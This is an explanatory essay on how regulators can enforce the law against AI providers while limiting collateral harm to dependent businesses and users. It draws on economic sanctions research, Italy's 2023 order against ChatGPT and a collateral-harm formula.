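# Enforcement against AI providers that spares dependent users and businesses

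## Who depends on an AI provider, and what a regulator can do to one

An AI provider is a company that develops an artificial intelligence model or system and supplies it to others. Examples include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google and Meta. When a provider breaks the law, for example by mishandling personal data or releasing a model without a legally required safety test, a public authority can fine it, order it to change its product, or stop it from supplying the product.

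Any of these steps can hurt people who had no part in the breach. A shop that uses the provider's model to answer customers cannot answer them once the model is gone. Lawyers and economists call this collateral harm, meaning loss that an enforcement measure causes to anyone other than its target. Most of it falls on dependent users and businesses, the people and firms that rely on the provider's service and did not commit the breach. A regulator who wants to end the breach and keep their losses small first has to know how AI gets from the company that makes it to the people who use it.

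### The supply chain

The chain starts with the developer, which trains a model. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Running a large model takes specialised chips in data centres, and many developers rent these from a cloud host, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that sells computing power. The host often also offers the developer's model to its own customers, who can add it to their existing account and pay for it on the same bill.

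Other software reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed way for one program to send a request to another and get a reply. A software company writes a product that sends its users' text to the model through the API and shows them the reply. Its users see the software company's name and may never learn whose model the product uses.

Businesses therefore buy AI in two ways. OpenAI's *1 million business customers* (2025) counted both organisations that pay for a workplace version of ChatGPT and organisations that use the models directly through the company's developer platform. The customers it listed included Booking.com, Commonwealth Bank, T-Mobile and Target, which all have many customers of their own. OpenAI has since put the number of businesses its products reach at 2.5 million, a total that counts a bank once however many people hold accounts there.

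An invented but ordinary case shows how the effects of an order pass down this chain. A dental practice with six staff rents its appointment software from a small software company. An assistant in the software reads the messages patients send in the evening, judges which are urgent and offers a time. The assistant uses another company's model. The software company buys access to that model from a cloud host, and its program sends each message to the model through the API.

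Now a regulator finds that the developer has broken a safety rule unrelated to dentistry, and orders it to withdraw the model the same day. The developer switches the model off and the cloud host takes it off its list. That evening a patient writes in with a swollen jaw. The software company's program passes the message on and gets an error code. If the company's engineers have set up a second model as a fallback, the assistant keeps working, perhaps with poorer judgement about what is urgent. Otherwise, the message sits unread until the receptionist comes in at eight.

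The regulator told the developer about the order, the developer told the cloud host and its other direct customers, and the software company found out from the host or from error codes. Nobody at the practice has heard yet, and the patient probably never will. The software company can switch to another model, but it has to rewrite its instructions, test the new model on urgent messages, and check that the new supplier may lawfully handle health data. This might take a small team two weeks, but the order gave it only an afternoon.

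The harm to the patient depended on how fast the order took effect and whether anyone along the chain had a substitute ready, and had little to do with how serious the breach was. The chain also branches at every link. One developer may supply several hosts and thousands of software companies, each with its own customers, and a regulator drafting a measure usually has the names of only the first few companies in the chain.

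### How many people and firms use AI

In the US, 25.0% of business establishments now use AI, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a figure that Goldman Sachs economists took from the Census Bureau's regular business survey. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) earlier put the share between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. ChatGPT alone has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Faisal (2026), *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*.

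The 25% is in one respect too low as a guide to how many people an order could hurt, because it counts firms, most of which are tiny, and big firms use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six successive rounds of the survey up to early October 2026 and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, against 23.3% of those with one to four. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which studied a special AI supplement to the same survey, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. The survey could also miss firms like the dental practice, whose manager might well answer "no" because, as far as she knows, she bought appointment software.

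In another respect the 25% is too high, because using AI is not the same as depending on it. Of the firms that *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* counted as users, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. That is far higher than the Census Bureau's share, which covers only the United States and only the two weeks before each survey. Yet nine in ten of the executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Many of these firms could presumably lose their AI tools for a week without much trouble, while others would have to close their phone lines, and an adoption rate doesn't distinguish between them.

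These surveys date from early 2026, and firms may rely on AI more now. The Census results are also hard to compare over time. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025, and since 19 October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence because of an executive order, as Willison describes.

### Models, services and open weights

An order has to specify what it applies to, and the model and the service are easy to confuse. The model is the file of weights, and the service is the product around it, including accounts, stored conversations, filters, prices and the app. For example, ChatGPT is a service, and GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the models OpenAI has released.

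Products and models do not match one to one. OpenAI's Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that can browse the web, send email and buy things for a user, run on several models. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes a system, new in November, that sends different tasks to different models, some of them much cheaper to run than the top one. One model can also serve any number of products. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI sells its GPT-6.1 Sol model to outside developers through the API. Each of those developers can build a service on it.

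If a regulator orders the withdrawal of one model, the service may be running on another the next day, which is good for its users but may not end the breach. If the regulator blocks the service instead, every other product that calls the same model keeps working. The right choice depends on whether the fault is in the service or the model. If the provider has been keeping children's conversations without permission, the fault is in the service, and withdrawing the model would cut off the dental practice without fixing the problem. If the model gives usable instructions for making a weapon, blocking the chatbot would inconvenience many people while the same instructions stayed available through the API.

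Most of the leading US providers keep the weights of their strongest models on machines they control, so every use passes through them and they can shut it off. Other developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, release some or all of their models with open weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can download, run, alter and pass on. An authority can forbid the developer to publish the next version and ask the websites that store the weights to take them down. But it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, nor can the developer shut them off.

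This limits the regulator, but it also protects some of the businesses a regulator would worry about. If the dental software company had been running an open-weight model on its own server, the order against the developer would have changed nothing that evening. Many firms that use open-weight models are less protected because they rent access from a cloud host, and a host that receives an order, or only fears one, can remove an open model from its list as easily as a closed one.

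### Five families of measure

Legal systems give regulators many powers under many names. Most of them can be sorted into five groups for working out who gets hurt.

- Service blocking cuts off access to a whole service or model. The authority may tell internet companies to block its address, tell Apple and Google to take the app out of their stores, or order the provider itself to withdraw the product.
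- Feature restriction disables or limits one function and leaves the rest running. The authority can impose it by order, or accept it as a formal promise from the provider, known as an undertaking.
- Licence conditions are duties attached to permission to operate, release or export a product. A provider that breaks them can lose the permission, and a government that controls exports can use that control to take a model off the market, as the US Commerce Department did with two of Anthropic's Claude models in June 2026.
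- Fines take money from the provider after a breach, or for each day that a breach goes on.
- Executive liability makes named managers legally responsible for the company's breach, in civil law, where they may have to pay or give up their posts, or in criminal law, where they may go to prison.

Feature restriction requires a provider to remove one part of a product and keep the rest working, which providers already do for their own reasons. When OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026, it left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and Forlini suggested at the time that their strict privacy laws might be why. ChatGPT kept working there without Dots until OpenAI made Dots available there in December. OpenAI made that choice itself, but the same controls would work under a regulator's order. A function that is part of the model's general ability, such as writing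 persuasive text, is much harder to separate out than an add-on like Dots.

The families also differ in when they affect dependent users and businesses. Blocking, or the loss of a licence, disrupts the dental practice on the day it takes effect. A fine affects the practice later, if at all, when the provider raises its prices or leaves the country. Relying on fines for that reason has a drawback, because a provider can pay one and continue the breach.

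### Why economic sanctions are a useful comparison

Governments have faced a version of this problem for much longer in economic sanctions, which restrict trade and finance to put pressure on another state or on particular people in it. A state usually has no authority over the target of its sanctions, so it forbids its own banks, exporters, insurers and shipping companies to deal with the target. Other people rely on the same commercial relationships, so a bank that stops handling a government's payments may also stop handling payments from a hospital in that country for medicine.

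Blocking an AI service works in much the same way. The authority acts on the app store, the internet company, the cloud host or the provider's own sales, and each of these also serves people who have done nothing wrong. A bank that is unsure whether a payment is lawful tends to refuse it, because refusing costs little compared with what a violation may cost. A cloud host that gets an order about one model has the same reason to drop the developer's other models too. Sanctions specialists call it overcompliance when a company refuses lawful dealings for fear of breaking a measure.

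In the 1990s, comprehensive embargoes, which ban nearly all trade and finance with a country, did great harm to civilians, above all in Iraq. Governments turned towards targeted sanctions on named people, firms, sectors or goods, with exemptions for food, medicine and aid. A regulator choosing between blocking an AI service and restricting one feature faces a similar choice of scale, and can look at how those sanctions and exemptions worked in practice.

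The comparison with sanctions has limits, some of which favour the regulator. A business can often change its AI provider within weeks, while people cannot easily leave a sanctioned country. A provider also loses income whenever its customers lose service, whereas a government under embargo may keep its revenue while its citizens go short, so harm to customers is more likely to put pressure on the target. Courts can generally reach a provider with staff, bank accounts and offices in their country more easily than a foreign head of state. Fines and executive liability are therefore realistic options against many providers, and they are the two families of measures that leave the service running.

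The advantage shrinks when a foreign provider has no office or assets in the regulator's country. The regulator can then do little except give orders to domestic internet companies, app stores and businesses, much like a state imposing sanctions. Wherever the provider is based, the more people rely on it, the more public complaint a block will cause, and the provider can use that complaint to argue for lifting the block before it has fixed anything.

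## What research on economic sanctions found

Iraq's government made good use of this kind of complaint in the 1990s. Its army invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the United Nations (UN) Security Council responded by banning almost all trade with Iraq. The ban outlasted the 1991 war because the Council would lift it only once Iraq had destroyed its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had imported about 70% of its food and paid for it with oil exports, which were now illegal. *Sanctions Sometimes Smart* (Drezner, 2011), a review of the research, cites estimates that Iraq lost between $175 billion and $250 billion in oil revenue, and that after five years a family's monthly food cost 250 times what it had before. The economy shrank by about half. Most policymakers had expected a coup to remove Saddam Hussein quickly, but he stayed in power, obstructed the weapons inspectors and blamed the UN for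 the hunger.

The argument came to focus on how many children had died. In 1995 researchers working with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization surveyed households in Baghdad, using interviewers from the Iraqi government, and estimated that sanctions had killed 567,000 children. One of them later went back with Jordanian interviewers and outside supervisors. The new teams could not confirm many of the deaths and found that the first survey had counted some miscarriages and stillbirths as child deaths, but few people noticed the correction. In 1999 Unicef, the UN's children's agency, ran a far larger survey, again with Iraqi government staff in the centre and south of the country. According to its results, deaths before the age of five in those areas had risen from 56 to 131 per 1,000 births in ten years. Unicef's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died if child mortality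 had kept falling as it did in the 1980s.

Three surveys since the fall of Saddam Hussein contradict those results. In 2004, 2006 and 2011, interviewers asked women across Iraq about every child they had borne. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) compares these surveys with the 1999 one. The later surveys show only a slight rise in child mortality after 1990 and a rate of around 40 per 1,000 in the late 1990s. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the Iraqi government rigged the 1999 data to get the embargo lifted. Mothers may leave out children who died long ago, and the organisers of the 2004 survey suspected that many had. They sent interviewers back to every household and still got low rates.

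The estimates had varied widely even before these surveys. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* records one estimate of 380,000 to 480,000 deaths from the war and the embargo between 1991 and 1998, and another of no more than 68,000 excess deaths between 1991 and 1996. *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, by the campaign group GICJ, still defends the high toll. However, three surveys that agree with one another are hard to dismiss. The embargo plainly impoverished Iraqis on a vast scale, but the death tolls that did most to turn opinion against it were probably far too high.

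Governments had other reasons to want narrower sanctions. The embargo enriched smugglers, and the programme under which the UN let Iraq sell some oil to buy food and medicine ended in a corruption scandal. Russia, China and France grew frustrated that they could not change the embargo once the Security Council had approved it. The question also became more pressing as the Council voted for economic sanctions twelve times in the 1990s, after only twice in the previous 45 years. From 1998 the Swiss, German and Swedish governments each brought diplomats and scholars together to design sanctions aimed at leaders and their backers.

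Those measures are now the usual form of sanction. When Drezner wrote in 2011, the UN had not imposed a comprehensive embargo in 15 years. An asset freeze stops banks from moving the money of a named person or company, and a travel ban keeps named people from crossing borders. A sectoral limit closes off one line of business, such as arms, luxury goods or long-term loans to state banks. The theory is that a ruler depends on a small circle of supporters, who will press him to give way once they lose money, while everyone else can still buy food.

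### Three purposes and their success rates

In *How and when do sanctions work?*, Biersteker and van Bergeijk describe three purposes of sanctions. A government can use them to coerce the target into changing its behaviour, which is the result people usually judge sanctions by. It can use them to constrain the target by making the forbidden activity harder or more expensive, whether or not the target wants to give it up. It can also use them to signal to the target, and to others who might copy it, that it takes a rule seriously enough to accept some harm to itself in enforcing it.

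One measure can serve all three purposes. An asset freeze on someone who finances terrorism may persuade him to stop, will leave him less to give if he doesn't, and serves as a warning to anyone else considering it. The embargo on Iraq did not make Saddam Hussein cooperate with inspectors, but Drezner judges that it was quite effective in keeping him from developing weapons of mass destruction.

The best evidence on targeted measures comes from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international research group. Its data, described in *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)* (Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues, 2018), cover every targeted sanction the UN imposed between 1991 and 2013, across 23 country regimes. The researchers divided these regimes into 63 episodes because a regime can last for decades and its demands can change, so a single verdict on the sanctions against Libya, for example,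 would mix periods of success and failure. For each episode, they recorded the purposes, the types of sanction, the targets, the other pressure on those targets and the unintended consequences.

The consortium rated UN targeted sanctions effective 22% of the time. Sanctions meant to coerce worked 10% of the time, and those meant to constrain or signal worked 27% of the time. With 63 episodes, 10% is about six successes at most, so judging two or three episodes differently would change the figure considerably. The gap between coercing and constraining is more reliable than either number, and it is plausible because constraining a target doesn't require its consent.

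Other researchers get different rates. The Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, keeps a database of almost 200 cases, covering both comprehensive and targeted sanctions, and its researchers count about one in three as a success. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the same cases in 1997 and put the rate at about 5%, largely because he thought military force had decided many of the outcomes. In a third database, which Drezner also cites, targets gave way in part or in full in 30% of cases and reached a negotiated settlement in another 25%. The success rate can therefore range from 5% to more than half, depending on whether a compromise counts and how much credit sanctions get when military force was also used or threatened. A regulator should not plan around any of these rates, but can learn something from the cases in which sanctions did better.

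### When sanctions work

Sanctions succeed more often when the target has a lot to lose. Biersteker and van Bergeijk measure this by the trade between the sanctioning country and the target in the year before the sanction, as a share of the target's economy. When that share is above 10%, sanctions succeed almost half the time, compared with 33% for all cases in the Peterson data.

Sanctions also tend to work early or not at all. About 40% of the successes came in the first year, while at least 60% of the failures lasted more than three years. A country under sanctions moves workers and money into other industries and finds other trading partners, and once its economy starts growing again, people conclude that the worst is over. Some of this pattern arises because governments lift sanctions that succeed and keep those that fail. Still, a target that has had years to adjust has less reason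 to give in than it had at the start.

Surprise matters for the same reason. A target that sees sanctions coming can stockpile goods, line up new suppliers and borrow elsewhere. Yet a threat that the target believes often works better than sanctions, because a target that is going to give in is better off doing so before it starts losing money. Governments therefore end up imposing sanctions disproportionately on targets that were stubborn or did not believe the threat. Biersteker and van Bergeijk cite Yemen's President Saleh, whose decision to step down in 2012 was reportedly due in part to threatened sanctions. They add that a government that fails to carry out a threat weakens its next one.

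Sanctions with narrow demands succeed more often than those with broad ones. Libya could comply in the 1990s by handing over named suspects, and a government can comply by holding an election by a given date, but a demand to "improve the human rights situation" doesn't specify what would count as compliance. Many sanctions have this problem. Maya Lester, a sanctions lawyer, said in testimony published by openparliament.ca that it seemed to her very rare for targeted sanctions to identify what a person must do to escape them.

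Leaders of democracies yield to sanctions more readily than autocrats, who can shift the losses onto their opponents and reward their friends with what remains. A leader who fears prison or death if he complies will risk holding out. Biersteker and van Bergeijk also report that in the UN cases a single type of sanction never worked, and that the effective episodes combined at least three. That may partly reflect how much the sanctioning governments cared, since those that impose several measures are probably also applying pressure in other ways.

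Many of the features that help a sanction put pressure on its target can also make it hurt bystanders. MERIP's *The Public Health Impact of Sanctions* (2000) found that embargoes do the most damage to public health when many countries join them, when they cover everything, when the target relies heavily on imports and when they take effect quickly. To make sanctions effective, Biersteker and van Bergeijk recommend acting jointly, quickly and where trade ties are close. A broad embargo that follows this advice will usually harm civilians more.

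### Whether narrower sanctions coerce less

Targeted sanctions were supposed to break this link by putting pressure on leaders while sparing everyone else. Drezner's review found moderate support for the view that they are "more humane but less effective". Several studies in the review link comprehensive sanctions to more repression or a steeper decline in human rights than targeted ones. Early assessments of whether UN targeted sanctions won concessions were disappointing. By one estimate, arms embargoes changed the target's behaviour less than 8% of the time. When Drezner wrote, financial sanctions had hurt the economies of Iran and North Korea without winning any concessions in negotiations. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, but only after the United States and the European Union had added much broader restrictions on its oil and banks, so that case does not clearly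 contradict his finding.

Drezner's suggested explanation is that targeted sanctions work only through the discontent of the elite, which a ruler can defuse if he is able to compensate his friends, while broad sanctions can also work through public unrest or a change of government. This creates an exception to the humane case for narrow measures when the target is a democracy. Comprehensive sanctions tend to bring quick concessions from democracies, and a short, heavy embargo may cause less suffering in total than a light one that lasts for years. Drezner also thinks governments like targeted sanctions partly because they cost the sender little and attract little criticism, and so can stay in place indefinitely whether they work or not.

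Biersteker and van Bergeijk are more hopeful. They argue that targeted sanctions are not significantly less effective on average, comparing the consortium's 22% with the Peterson Institute's 33%. That comparison doesn't settle much, because the two groups scored different cases by different rules. In *Can Sanctions Be Smart?* (Foreign Affairs, 2022), practitioners replying to a later article by Drezner objected that critics focus on country-wide measures and overlook newer programmes against terrorism, corruption and weapons trafficking, which can target a named person or firm in any country. Drezner himself grants in *Targeted sanctions in a world of global finance* (2015) that financial sanctions on selected targets can cost a country about as much as broader ones, with fewer side effects.

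The clearest evidence that narrow sanctions can hurt their intended targets comes from Russia. *The sword and the shield* compares Russian firms that the United States and the European Union sanctioned from 2014 with similar unsanctioned firms. The sanctioned firms lost revenue, assets and staff, especially in industries that relied on Western services. Firms that the Russian state considered strategic did better because the state protected them at its own expense. Despite the losses to sanctioned firms, Russia did not give up Crimea, and in 2022 it invaded the rest of Ukraine.

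### Estimating deaths under sanctions

Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025) tested in *The Lancet Global Health* whether sanctions increase deaths, using death rates for seven age groups in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021 and a database of sanctions by the United States, the European Union and the UN. If targeted measures had solved the humanitarian problem, sanctions in recent decades should not have caused more deaths.

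Their basic model compares each country with itself over time. For each age group it takes the form

ln(m) = βS + γX + c + t

where m is the death rate in a country in a given year, and S is 1 if the country is under sanctions that year and 0 if it isn't. X stands for other things that affect health, including income, girls' schooling, democracy and war. The term c is a constant for each country, which absorbs fixed features such as geography, and t is a constant for each year, which absorbs worldwide changes such as new vaccines. The number of interest is β, the change in the death rate that goes with sanctions once the model has allowed for everything else.

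The estimated rise in the death rate was 8.4 log points, or nearly 9%, for children under five and 2.4 log points, or about 2.4%, for people between 60 and 80. Subtracting the deaths the model predicted without sanctions from actual deaths gave an estimate of 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 from unilateral sanctions, meaning those the United States or the European Union imposed without the UN (95% confidence interval 367,838 to 760,677). That is 3.6% of all deaths in the sanctioned countries, and close to some estimates of annual war deaths, including civilians. The interval covers statistical noise but not the chance that the model is wrong.

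Governments may impose sanctions on countries that are already in trouble, so the estimated effect of sanctions may include deaths that a coup or civil war caused. Rodríguez and colleagues tried to deal with this in several ways. They gave more weight to the unsanctioned cases that most resembled the sanctioned ones (entropy balancing). They also checked death rates before sanctions began, which were not detectably different from what the model predicted. Under economic sanctions, infant mortality was 5.9 log points higher in the first three years, 8.3 in the next three and 10.0 after that.

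The timing is good evidence that rising deaths did not bring on the sanctions. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that a crisis at about the same time caused the deaths. Such crises are common because sanctions often begin in response to a stolen election or a massacre.

To address that problem, the study used an instrumental variable, a factor that makes sanctions more likely but has no other effect on deaths. The instrument was the distance between a country's voting record in the UN General Assembly and those of the United States and Europe, which seldom sanction friendly governments. A government that votes against the United States might also run its economy badly, so the study added controls for trade and economic policy, and the effect held in most versions. With this method, the results were consistently significant for newborns and infants but inconsistent for older groups.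 The evidence that sanctions kill small children is therefore stronger than the evidence for the total death estimate, about half of which is people over five.

The model showed no significant effect for UN sanctions, but the researchers warn that their data cannot rule out a substantial harmful one. They mention that UN decisions receive greater public scrutiny, which could mean that UN sanctions are designed more carefully and do less harm to civilians. However, *Beyond national resilience* (Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues, 2025) points to an earlier study by Gutmann and colleagues, which found that UN sanctions reduced life expectancy more than American ones did. Because the two studies disagree about which sanctions are worse, a regulator cannot safely treat either as proof that a particular design spares people.

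Iran has been under some of the heaviest sanctions anywhere, yet Majdzadeh (2026), in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, sees no break in its life expectancy that matches changes in the sanctions. He argues that the harm appears earlier, in medicine shortages, delayed purchases, interrupted treatment and higher costs for families, and that the health system and households absorb much of it before it shows up in death statistics. A 20-year study of Iran that he co-wrote did find recurrent pressure on access to care and medicines. His explanation is plausible but hard to test against the simpler one, that sanctions killed few people in Iran.

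Economists have drawn different conclusions from the same data about how much sanctions contributed to Venezuela's economic collapse. Santos and two co-authors argued in 2026 that sanctions had little to do with it, since 52% of the fall in national income between 2013 and 2023 came before the first financial sanctions in August 2017. Rodríguez (2026), in *The Role of Sanctions in Venezuela's Collapse*, replied that they had counted 2017 as a year without sanctions and that the correct share was 35.6%. By his figures, the economy shrank by an average of 6.7% a year from 2013 to 2016 and 23.5% a year from 2017 to 2020.

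His more general point is that a recovery in oil prices can hide the effect of sanctions. Prices fell by 66% between 2012 and 2016, then began to recover just as sanctions arrived. Suppose that the price halves before sanctions and then recovers fully, while sanctions cut production by three quarters. Oil income halves in the first period and halves again in the second. Someone looking only at this steady decline would conclude that sanctions did nothing, although they caused the whole fall in production. The opposite claim, that sanctions caused the decline, also calls for care, because other problems in Venezuela were worsening at the time, including the blackouts of 2019.

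Rodríguez has an interest in this debate because he has been an expert witness in litigation about Venezuela. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank that Weisbrot co-directs, funded the *Lancet* study. The authors disclosed these ties and published their data, so others can check the work. Sanctions very probably raise death rates among young children in at least some countries, but the figure of 564,258 is too uncertain to treat as a count.

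### How far the comparison with an AI provider holds

The sanctions studies mostly concern states, armed groups and the people around them, so they apply to AI providers only by analogy. The first difference is jurisdiction. When a regulator with authority over a provider orders it to switch off a feature or delete data, the order constrains the provider directly, and customers lose only what it covers. The 10% success rate for coercion has little bearing on such an order. The rate becomes relevant when the provider is out of the regulator's reach and the regulator blocks the service, hoping that lost business will change the provider's mind.

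Even then, the regulator may have an easier target than most governments that impose sanctions. Drezner complained that the research was of little use to officials, because it implied that they should threaten friendly democracies over minor matters when the cases they cared about were Iran and North Korea. Many AI cases resemble the easy kind. The provider is a company with shareholders and no ideological stake in keeping children's data, and the regulator can describe exactly what it wants. But Drezner's review also found that targets concede more readily when they do not expect frequent conflicts with the same government. A provider expects to face the same regulator over every new model, so it may fight a small demand to avoid setting a precedent.

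How much a provider fears losing revenue depends on the size of the market, which is the equivalent of the trade ties that Biersteker and van Bergeijk measured. A provider that earns a fifth of its income in the European Union will take a threatened block there very seriously, while one that earns 1% of its income in a small country may leave, and the country's users will bear nearly all the loss. If compliance would mean giving up the product its whole business depends on, a provider can also behave like a ruler with nothing to lose and hold out in the hope of a favorable court ruling or a change of government. Its home state may also protect it, as Russia protected its strategic firms.

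Customers' payments give the regulator its leverage, but a block also hurts those customers. Both the leverage and the harm depend on how easily customers can switch suppliers. Suppose a regulator blocks a model for two months. The company that makes the dental practice's appointment software needs two weeks to move to another model and may never return. If it doesn't, the provider loses that income permanently. An insurer that has spent a year building its claims process around the same model cannot move. It goes without for two months and then returns, so the provider loses only two months of fees. The insurer suffers about four times as long as the software company, puts less lasting pressure on the provider, and is far more likely to complain to the regulator.

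If this is right, blocking creates the most pressure relative to the harm it does when customers can leave easily, and the least when they are locked in. That ratio is also poor when most users pay nothing. According to Faisal, only a little over 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are paying subscribers. A block would cut off roughly eleven non-subscribers for every subscriber, and each non-subscriber brings in much less money.

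Research on comprehensive embargoes found that they did the most harm to people with little political influence, because the government of the sanctioned country decided who went without. An AI provider under a cap on its computing or sales would presumably serve its largest contracts first and make small firms and free users wait. A regulator that imposes a partial limit without specifying who should keep access leaves that decision to the company it is trying to discipline.

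Sanctions and AI blocks differ most in the scale of the harm. People die under sanctions because hospitals and households cannot get medicine and food, while losing a chatbot is far less harmful for most users. The deaths in the *Lancet* study therefore can't be used to estimate how many people an AI block would hurt. The harm spreads in a more similar way, passing down a chain of businesses in both cases. As in Iran, the first signs would be small, such as failed requests and unanswered messages from patients.

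A regulator will also have trouble measuring the harm. Iraq's government supplied the interviewers for the survey that measured the embargo's effect on Iraqi children, and it wanted the survey to show severe harm. An AI provider facing a block is in a similar position, because it holds most of the records of who uses its service and how heavily. Its figures may well be accurate, but a regulator should get figures from cloud hosts, software companies and their customers before relying on the provider's.

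## Setting the aim and estimating who would be hurt

Before choosing a measure, a regulator has to write down what the measure must achieve and then estimate how much it would hurt the people who depend on the provider. The aim comes first because it determines how long the measure lasts, and every extra day adds to the harm.

### The conduct, the purpose and the test for lifting

The description of the conduct should be precise enough for an engineer at the provider to tell whether the conduct has stopped. For example, an engineer could check whether the provider is still "storing the conversations of users under 13 without a parent's consent", but "unsafe handling of children's data" is too vague to check.

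Enforcement, like sanctions, may aim to coerce, constrain or signal, and the aim affects how long a measure should last. A measure meant to constrain the provider works from the first day and has to stay in place until the danger has gone. One meant to coerce achieves nothing until the provider gives in. Since successful sanctions tend to succeed early, the regulator should set a date for reviewing a coercive measure that has not worked. A signal has most of its effect when it is announced, so keeping a service down for another month to make the same point greatly harms customers and adds little.

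The test for lifting the measure should consist of conditions that the provider can meet by itself and an outsider can check, and it should state who will check them and how quickly. Sanctions often lack such a test, so the target has to guess what would end them. With an AI service, the customers also have to guess how long the block will last. The company that makes the dental practice's software needs two weeks to move to another model, which is worth doing if the block will last five months but not if it will last five days.

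### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote a good test of this kind in 2023, but only after Italians had already lost the service.

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI paused ChatGPT because a fault let some users see other people's chat histories and personal details. Ten days later the Garante's president signed an urgent order against the company. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, set out the four findings behind it. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, and had no proper legal basis for collecting that data to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes gave wrong information about real people. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

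The Garante ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy and to report within 20 days on what it had done to comply. A chatbot can't answer a question without processing what the user types, so OpenAI shut off access from Italy on 31 March.

Users had no warning of the order. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found no earlier press report hinting at it, and there was no timetable for the service's return. Within days the deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, complained that young people, companies and start-ups had lost a tool they worked with.

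OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 3 April, met its board by video on 5 April and then asked it to lift the order. On 11 April the Garante issued a second decision, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (Garante Privacy, 2023), which listed nine measures. Seven were due by 30 April, and the Garante would suspend the first order from the day OpenAI completed them. The other two could follow later.

| What the Garante found | What OpenAI had to do before the service returned | What could wait |
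|---|---|---|
| No information for people about the use of their data | Publish a notice covering users and non-users, and show it to everyone at sign-up or first return | Run an information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May |
| No proper legal basis for using data in training | Stop relying on a contract with users, rely on consent or "legitimate interest", and give people a way to object | |
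| Wrong information about real people | Offer a way to request correction, or deletion where correction was technically impossible | |
| No check on age | Ask every user's age and turn away anyone who gave an age under 18 | Submit a plan for real age verification by 31 May and start on it by 30 September |

An official could check almost all the conditions for restoring the service from an ordinary computer, by looking for a web page, a form or a question at sign-up. The Garante accepted a crude temporary age check, which a child could pass by typing in a false birthday, and gave OpenAI months to build something better. If it had insisted on real age verification first, Italians could have been without ChatGPT until the autumn. Because it suspended the first order instead of revoking it, it could act again quickly if OpenAI did a poor job.

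OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, two days before the deadline (Fortune, 2023). It had written a longer privacy policy, linked to it from the sign-up page, and added a form users could fill in to keep their chats out of training (Privacy Laws & Business, *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*). Some of the new information also went to users elsewhere in Europe and beyond (ANSA, *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT*, 2023).

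The block constrained OpenAI only to a limited extent. It kept Italian children off the service and stopped new Italian chats from entering the training data, but it could not remove what OpenAI had already used to train its models. The block was much more effective as coercion, because OpenAI wanted its market back and the demands were narrow and easy to meet. Sanctions also work best under these conditions.

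OpenAI had no list of conditions to work from for the first twelve days, and it needed another seventeen days once it had one. If the Garante had drawn up the list before it signed the first order, Italians might have had the service back more than a week sooner. The list might have been slightly worse, though, because the Garante drew on what OpenAI told it in the talks.

The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. The Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. PPC Land reported, after the court published its reasons, that the court had ruled on jurisdiction without examining whether OpenAI had complied with the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written before those reasons came out, argues that the 2023 order had considerable practical effect even though no fine has survived. That seems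 right, so the privacy changes of April 2023 are most of what the case has achieved.

### Listing the people who would lose

Once the regulator knows what it might cut off and for roughly how long, it can list who would lose access. It should list at least four groups separately, because they differ in size, in how much each member would lose and in how easily they could switch.

A great many consumers use the service for schoolwork, letters, searches and advice. Most would lose little from a day without it, and most can open another chatbot within minutes.

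Business customers include firms that buy directly from the provider and firms further down the chain, such as the dental practice. Most of these indirect customers will not be on the provider's customer list.

Critical operators, such as hospitals, emergency call centres, power companies and payment systems, are organisations whose failure would endanger other people or stop essential services. There are few of them, but they may need to test a new system or get it approved before they can switch.

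The last group is people attached to companion chatbots, products that act as a friend or romantic partner. A rival's chatbot is a poor substitute because it has no history with the user, and some users are distressed even when the provider only changes the character. Any dollar figure for this harm would be arbitrary, so the regulator can record how many such users there are, how many are children, and what support they would have on the day the service stops.

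### The collateral-harm formula

For the other three groups a rough sum is possible:

collateral harm = sum over groups of (number × daily loss × share without a substitute × days)

The number is how many people or firms in the group use the service. The daily loss is what one of them loses, in money or in time valued as money, on a day with neither the service nor a substitute. A substitute is anything that does the job well enough, including a rival model, older software or a member of staff. The share without a substitute falls as people switch, so the regulator calculates the loss separately for each stretch of days and adds the results.

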